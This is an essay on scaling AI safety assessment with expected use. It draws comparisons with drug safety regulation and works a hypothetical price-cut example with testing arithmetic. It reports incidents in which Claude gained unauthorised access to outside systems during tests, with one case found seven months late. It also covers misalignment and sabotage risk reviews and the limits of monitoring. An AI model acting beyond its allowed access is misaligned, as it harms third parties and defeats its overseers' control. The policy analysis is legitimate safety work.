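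The trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, were too small to confirm a rare harm. About 10,000 infants received the vaccine in trials before its approval in the United States in 1998. Five of them developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel, too few to prove that the vaccine was the cause. After doctors had vaccinated hundreds of thousands of infants, it became clear that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus knew to look for this harm, so each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

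By default, companies that sell a new medicine in the EU submit a safety report every six months for its first two years on the market, every year for the next two and then every three years. The reports must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine, because 50 cases of liver failure among 10,000 patients is a much higher rate than 50 among 10 million. None of the AI frameworks or laws described above requires developers to publish how much people use each model.

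AI developers also monitor their models after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training and blocking safeguards, and Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing. Developers can examine conversations directly, whereas drug companies wait for a doctor to suspect a side effect. But developers often cannot see what happened next, such as whether a customer's program acted on a wrong answer. They cannot monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, nor can they withdraw it as a manufacturer can withdraw a vaccine.

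Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and patients. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but a company that wants to market it for a new disease needs evidence for that use. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, so its developer may never learn that customers have found a new use for it.

Cheaper medicines usually face less scrutiny than expensive ones. When a patent expires and other companies start selling low-cost copies, use may rise, but EU law generally exempts those companies from filing periodic safety reports. By then, patients have usually taken the medicine for ten years or more, and regulators know most of its side effects. Luna's price, by contrast, fell by 80 per cent three weeks after its release.

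## Should safety assessment scale with expected use?

A developer that wanted its safety assessments to keep up with use could test a model more deeply before release, reassess it when its use passes a set level, or monitor it continuously. Deeper testing depends on a forecast of use, while the other two are based on actual use.

### Three forms of usage-scaled assessment

For deeper testing before release, the developer forecasts how many times people will use the model for each kind of work and decides how many failures it could accept in each. If it expects *N* uses and accepts *H* failures, the highest acceptable failure rate is *H*/*N*. By the rule of three, it needs 3*N*/*H* tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the model's failure rate is no higher than this.

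Under a usage trigger, the developer reassesses a model when its use passes a level fixed in advance. The trigger could be the number of requests, the share of work that nobody reviews, or a new permission such as deleting records. Triggers based on volume work best when they are set as multiples rather than fixed increments. Growth from a million to a billion requests a day would lead to four reassessments if the developer reassessed after every fivefold rise, but 999 if it did so after every extra million.

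With continuous monitoring, the developer checks a random sample of real requests and acts when failures reach a statistical limit. Suppose it checks a million requests a week and accepts a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, or 10 failures a week in the sample. Chance will often produce 11 or 12, so the developer acts only at 20. A model that fails at the accepted rate will then cause a false alarm about once every five and a half years. If the failure rate doubles, the developer has about a 50 per cent chance of noticing within a week, and if it triples, the chance is about 98 per cent. If use rises fivefold, the developer would have to lower the accepted rate to 1 in 500,000 to keep the total number of failures constant, and check five million requests a week to detect increases as reliably.

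Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that software can search very large numbers of records. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, had found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It missed a fourth, from January, because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found that case in August and then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found nothing else as serious. But even a search this large finds failures only after they have happened, and the January case was found seven months later.

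### A price cut, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to cut the price of a cheap model by 80 per cent. Customers use the model to sort emails and approve refunds, and some also want it to delete old records. The developer first forecasts use over the next three months. Published estimates of the price elasticity of demand for a single model run from about 0.7 to 2, which would mean 3 to 25 times as much use. The developer chooses 1.5, which gives 11.2 times as much. Customers don't yet use the model to delete records, so there is no existing use for the elasticity to multiply, and the developer has to ask them what they plan.

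It then sets the number of failures it could accept and compares the resulting rate with what its tests have shown. All the figures are hypothetical.

| | Sorting emails | Approving refunds | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in three months, old price | 100 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Forecast after the cut | 1.12 billion | 11.2 million | 300,000 |
| Acceptable number of failures | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
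| Acceptable failure rate | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tests so far, all without a failure | 1 million | 5,000 | 0 |
| Highest plausible failure rate | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 1,667 | Unknown |
| Decision | Proceed | Retest | Withhold the permission |

The existing tests are enough for emails, because even at the highest plausible rate, the model would misfile about 3,400 urgent complaints, below the limit of 10,000.

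The refund tests were also enough at the old price, when the model would have made at most about 600 mistakes. After the price cut, it could make 6,700. The developer now needs 16,800 tests without a failure, 11,800 more than it has. If a person paid $30 an hour spends a minute checking each result, the extra tests cost $5,900. If the extra tests reveal several failures, the developer will have to fix the model or have a person approve refunds, because further testing won't make the model safer.

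Before letting the model delete records, the developer needs 300,000 clean tests in realistic copies of customers' databases. Checking the results would cost $150,000, and building the copies would cost more. The developer can cut the price without waiting for these tests, as long as it doesn't let the model delete anything.

If the refund tests will take too long, the developer can stage the price cut. The existing tests cover 3.3 million refunds, or 3.3 times the old number. If tests cover *m* times the old use and the elasticity is ε, the price can fall to this fraction of its old level:

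*m*^(−1/ε)

At an elasticity of 1.5, the lowest price the developer could charge before the tests is 45 per cent of the old price, so it could halve the price now and make the rest of the cut afterwards. At an elasticity of 2, the lowest price is 55 per cent of the old one, so halving it now would be too large a cut.

The decision also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the expected number of queries by a measured failure probability, and repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. Developers should choose a definition before seeing the results, because they may otherwise be tempted to pick the one that allows the price cut.

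### Whether harm grows with exposure

The argument for scaling safety assessment with expected use is based on the premise that expected harm grows with use. This is true of ordinary mistakes unless the failure rate falls as fast as use grows. For catastrophes, a model's capabilities may matter far more than how many people use it.

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, support this objection. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals that the developer did not intend), but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had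 also cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

A model's capability can matter more than how much it is used. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model can cause a certain disaster, and that if it can, every million uses carry a 10 per cent chance of that disaster. The risk from a million uses is then 0.1 per cent. Five times as much use raises it to about 0.4 per cent, but a new model with a 20 per cent chance of having the capability raises it to 2 per cent even if use does not grow.

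The amount of customer use may also be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through customers' use, and a price cut for customers has little effect on internal use.

However, limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, safety depends on how often it tries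 and how often safeguards stop it, so the number of uses matters more. Safeguards can also lapse. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. The more requests a model receives, the more can pass through such a gap.

Cheaper inference can also increase what a model can do for a given amount of money. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that giving a model ten times as much computing for a task can help as much as giving it three to ten times as much training. After an 80 per cent price cut, the same budget buys five times as much reasoning. A developer can allow for this by testing the model at launch with a much larger budget than customers can yet afford, although extra computing often stops improving performance at some point.

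The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Even so, capability should remain the main trigger for assessing catastrophic risk. Scaling assessment with expected use helps more with harms that are serious but not catastrophic, such as large numbers of wrong refunds or lost records. Most company frameworks leave these harms out.

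Even for these harms, tokens are a poor measure of exposure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a frequent but mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophe. To estimate what copyright violations might cost a company in a year, it multiplies the number of queries by the loss and by the chances that a user tries to get around the safeguards, that the request involves copyrighted material, that the model fails and that legal liability follows. A safety benchmark measures only the model's failures, so the other numbers have to come from elsewhere.

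In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during a cybersecurity test. Counting tokens would not have revealed the problem, but checking which agents could reach the internet might have. Usage triggers should therefore be based on the number of specific kinds of actions, such as deletions or payments.

### Whether price predicts exposure

A forecast that ranges from 3 to 25 times as much use is a weak basis for deciding how much to test. A few large customers can outweigh the effect of price, as when use of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter rose after a discount ended. Use can also grow without a price cut if someone releases better software for running agents.

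This objection applies most to deeper testing before release, because usage triggers depend on actual requests, whatever caused them. The two approaches work better together. Suppose the developer runs its 16,800 refund tests, and use then grows 25-fold instead of 11-fold. The tests would no longer rule out 4,500 mistakes, more than twice the limit. If the developer had set a trigger at 11.2 million refunds, the level its tests covered, it would have known when to test again.

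A price cut is still a useful early warning because the developer chooses the date and can prepare. Much of the response to a cut comes within weeks, so the developer should have the tests ready beforehand.

For open-weight models, usage triggers and monitoring hardly work, so the developer has to do all its testing before release and should assume heavy use. Ord argued that open-weight models would matter somewhat less if good performance required a lot of computing for each task, since users would have to pay for it. But falling inference prices make that cost less of a barrier.

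If the cost of extra assessments raised the price of closed models, some customers would switch to open-weight models that nobody monitors. Total harm could then rise if the open-weight models failed more often. A rule that applies only where regulators can measure use would therefore have to add little enough to prices that few customers switch.

### What a new assessment could detect

Repeating the launch tests after a price cut would reveal little, because the model is the same. A reassessment has to include the new work that customers are giving the model.

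Real use provides material for such tests. If a sample of a million requests contains only 100 refund requests, finding no failures among them puts an upper limit of 3 per cent on their failure rate, as in the earlier example. If refunds later grow to 1 in 100 requests, a sample of the same size contains 10,000 of them, and finding no failures lowers the limit to 0.03 per cent. A reassessment can therefore be much more informative than the original assessment without being larger.

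Testing a model on replayed conversations would still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues, who tested this method, aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. At that rate, a billion replies would contain 30,000 cases. They also warned against treating their results as evidence that the method can cope with "step-changes in model affordances", such as sudden access to new tools. A price cut could bring such a change if customers then connect a model to their payment systems.

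Testers can find rare failures more easily by choosing inputs likely to cause them, but Schwarzer and Niekum note that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. An agent that tries to delete real files could succeed, so the database tests in the worked example would need to run on isolated copies.

For catastrophic risks, it is even less clear that a new assessment would detect a change. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Repeating a weak assessment more often would add cost but little assurance, so for these risks, better methods and more access for outside evaluators should come before more frequent reports.

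Evaluators can already assess both a company's models and how the company uses them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. It covered whichever models the companies were using during a fixed period of about a month. A similar assessment of customers' agents could examine what the agents have permission to do and how often a person checks their work.

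### Whether the benefit justifies the cost

In the worked example, the extra refund tests are cheap compared with the mistakes they might prevent. If each wrong refund costs $200, the 6,700 mistakes that the existing tests can't rule out would cost $1.3 million. Spending $5,900 on the extra tests is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.4 per cent chance both that the failure rate is high enough to cause that many mistakes and that the tests would lead the developer to fix it.

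Further testing of the email sorter would cost more than the errors it could prevent. If each misfiled complaint costs $20, the 3,400 that could plausibly still occur would cost $67,000, while another million tests checked by people would cost $500,000. But the model sorts a hundred emails for every refund it approves, so a rule based only on volume would require the most testing where it is least useful. The depth of an assessment should also depend on how much a failure costs and how uncertain the failure rate is.

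The developer may have little reason to pay even for the worthwhile tests. If a refund request uses as many tokens as an email did in the earlier example with Luna, 11.2 million requests would bring in about $5,800 at the reduced price, less than the $5,900 retest would cost. Customers would bear most of the cost of any wrong refunds, which is a reason to require the tests. But the developer might respond to a requirement by forbidding refund decisions instead of paying, and customers would then lose a cheap, useful service even if the model was reliable.

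Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how rules that depend on what people use AI for can burden a wide range of businesses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect matters such as employment, insurance or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill might have covered even advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses from the rules for users, but they think such rules could still discourage companies from adopting AI.

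Scaling safety assessment with expected use would put most of the work on developers. Caputo (2025) saw a similar advantage in rules based on training, which spare users and place the burden on the large companies best able to bear it. But smaller developers could still struggle. OpenAI could easily afford $150,000 for a set of database tests, but a start-up might not be able to. Requiring fewer tests from developers whose models are used less would help, but if 100 small developers could each cause 2,000 wrong refunds, together they could cause 200,000.

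A trigger can also encourage evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if rules applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. With a volume trigger, a developer might sell the same model under several names to keep each one below the threshold. Regulators could prevent this by adding up the use of all versions with the same trained parameters.

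### Limits on permissions, requests and prices

Limiting what a model can do is often cheaper than testing it further. If wrong refunds cost $200 on average and the developer caps the refunds the model can approve at $50, the expected harm falls by at least 75 per cent, enough to offset a fourfold rise in use. Customers could make deletions reversible for 30 days, so that most disastrous ones could be undone with little trouble. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists similar controls on the company's internal use of its models, including isolated test environments, software that blocks actions and reviews of code changes.

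Limits work only if someone checks them. In the four incidents, Claude was told during testing that it had no internet access, but it did. Request limits are also weaker than they look, because providers usually set them per customer. A thousand customers, each capped at a million requests a day, can together make a billion a day.

Staged price cuts would let a developer see how use responds before it lowers the price further. They have had no prominent advocate, and they delay the benefits of cheaper AI for everyone. In the worked example, customers would pay about $79,000 more over three months for work they already do if the developer halved the price instead of cutting it by 80 per cent, and some would put off new work. Retesting refunds would cost far less. A developer that waited would also lose customers to rivals, and an agreement among developers to delay price cuts would probably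 break competition law. A developer can avoid most of these problems by cutting the price at once and holding back only the riskiest permissions.

### Liability and insurance

If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to test even if no one told them how much testing to do. Insurance could strengthen this incentive if insurers charged by exposure, as some car insurers charge by the mile. Suppose an insurer bases its premium on the highest plausible failure rate. Each refund decision would cost 12 cents to insure after 5,000 tests without a failure, and about 3.6 cents after 16,800. Over 11.2 million refunds, the developer would save more than $900,000 on insurance by spending $5,900 on the retest.

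Insurers would need failure data that hardly anyone publishes, and harm to third parties is often hard to trace to a model. No insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, so developers would still have too little reason to prevent them.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a different approach to liability, in which developers who chose to meet the safety standards of private bodies overseen by government would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes these bodies as competing in a marketplace. The protection would give developers less reason to buy insurance priced by exposure. The standards could compensate by requiring more testing as use grew, but competition might lead the private bodies to require less.

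### Token taxes

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argued that researchers should study token taxes, which governments would add to the price of inference. Their reasons are economic. They worry that AI will replace workers whose wages governments now tax, and they want countries that use AI without building it to receive some of the revenue.

Such a tax would be a weak safety measure. A 10 per cent tax after an 80 per cent price cut would still leave the price 78 per cent lower than before. At an elasticity of one, people would use the model 4.5 times as much as before, instead of 5 times. A 400 per cent tax would be needed to cancel the price cut. A token tax would also be the same for a summary and a deletion that used the same number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues would exempt services that businesses sell to other businesses, and would delay the tax until AI had begun to transform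 the economy, so that cheaper AI could spread widely.

Irwin and colleagues' plan for enforcing the tax could be more useful for safety than the tax itself. Cloud companies would keep independent counts of tokens, and tax authorities could compare these with what developers reported. If the counts proved unreliable, the authorities could charge a standard amount for each type of model or require access to the developer's systems. Regulators would need similar counts to enforce usage triggers, along with information about what agents were doing. Companies that run open-weight models themselves could escape both the tax and the triggers. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching international registers of advanced chips to find these companies, but a register would not show what models were doing on the chips.

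One proposal is to tax AI use by the number of tokens rather than the number of arithmetic operations. Under a tax on operations, a developer that halved the computing needed for 1,000 tokens would pay half as much tax for the same work. Safety rules based on operations would have a similar flaw, because a model that became more efficient would appear to be used less even if its use hadn't changed.

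### Rules based on training or company size

Thresholds based on training compute are simple, but they become less informative when models can improve by reasoning for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord warned that this could "derail" governance based on such thresholds. By October, he wrote only that it would complicate them. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute per task. It would then perform like models above California's training threshold while remaining far below it. Ord still favored keeping thresholds, since the most capable models are likely to need a lot of training, but he suggested relying more on capability tests that allow for large inference budgets.

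Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight when something else in the company goes wrong. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next. They argue that a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring, even if it could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

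A developer can't fall below a threshold based on research spending just by cutting prices, as it could with one based on revenue. A research-spending threshold would spare small companies, but it would miss a cheap, popular model from a developer that spends little on research. A law could use research spending to decide which companies have duties, and the number and kind of actions their models take to decide when those companies must reassess their models. It could also cover smaller developers whose models take many risky actions, such as payments or deletions, without anyone reviewing them.
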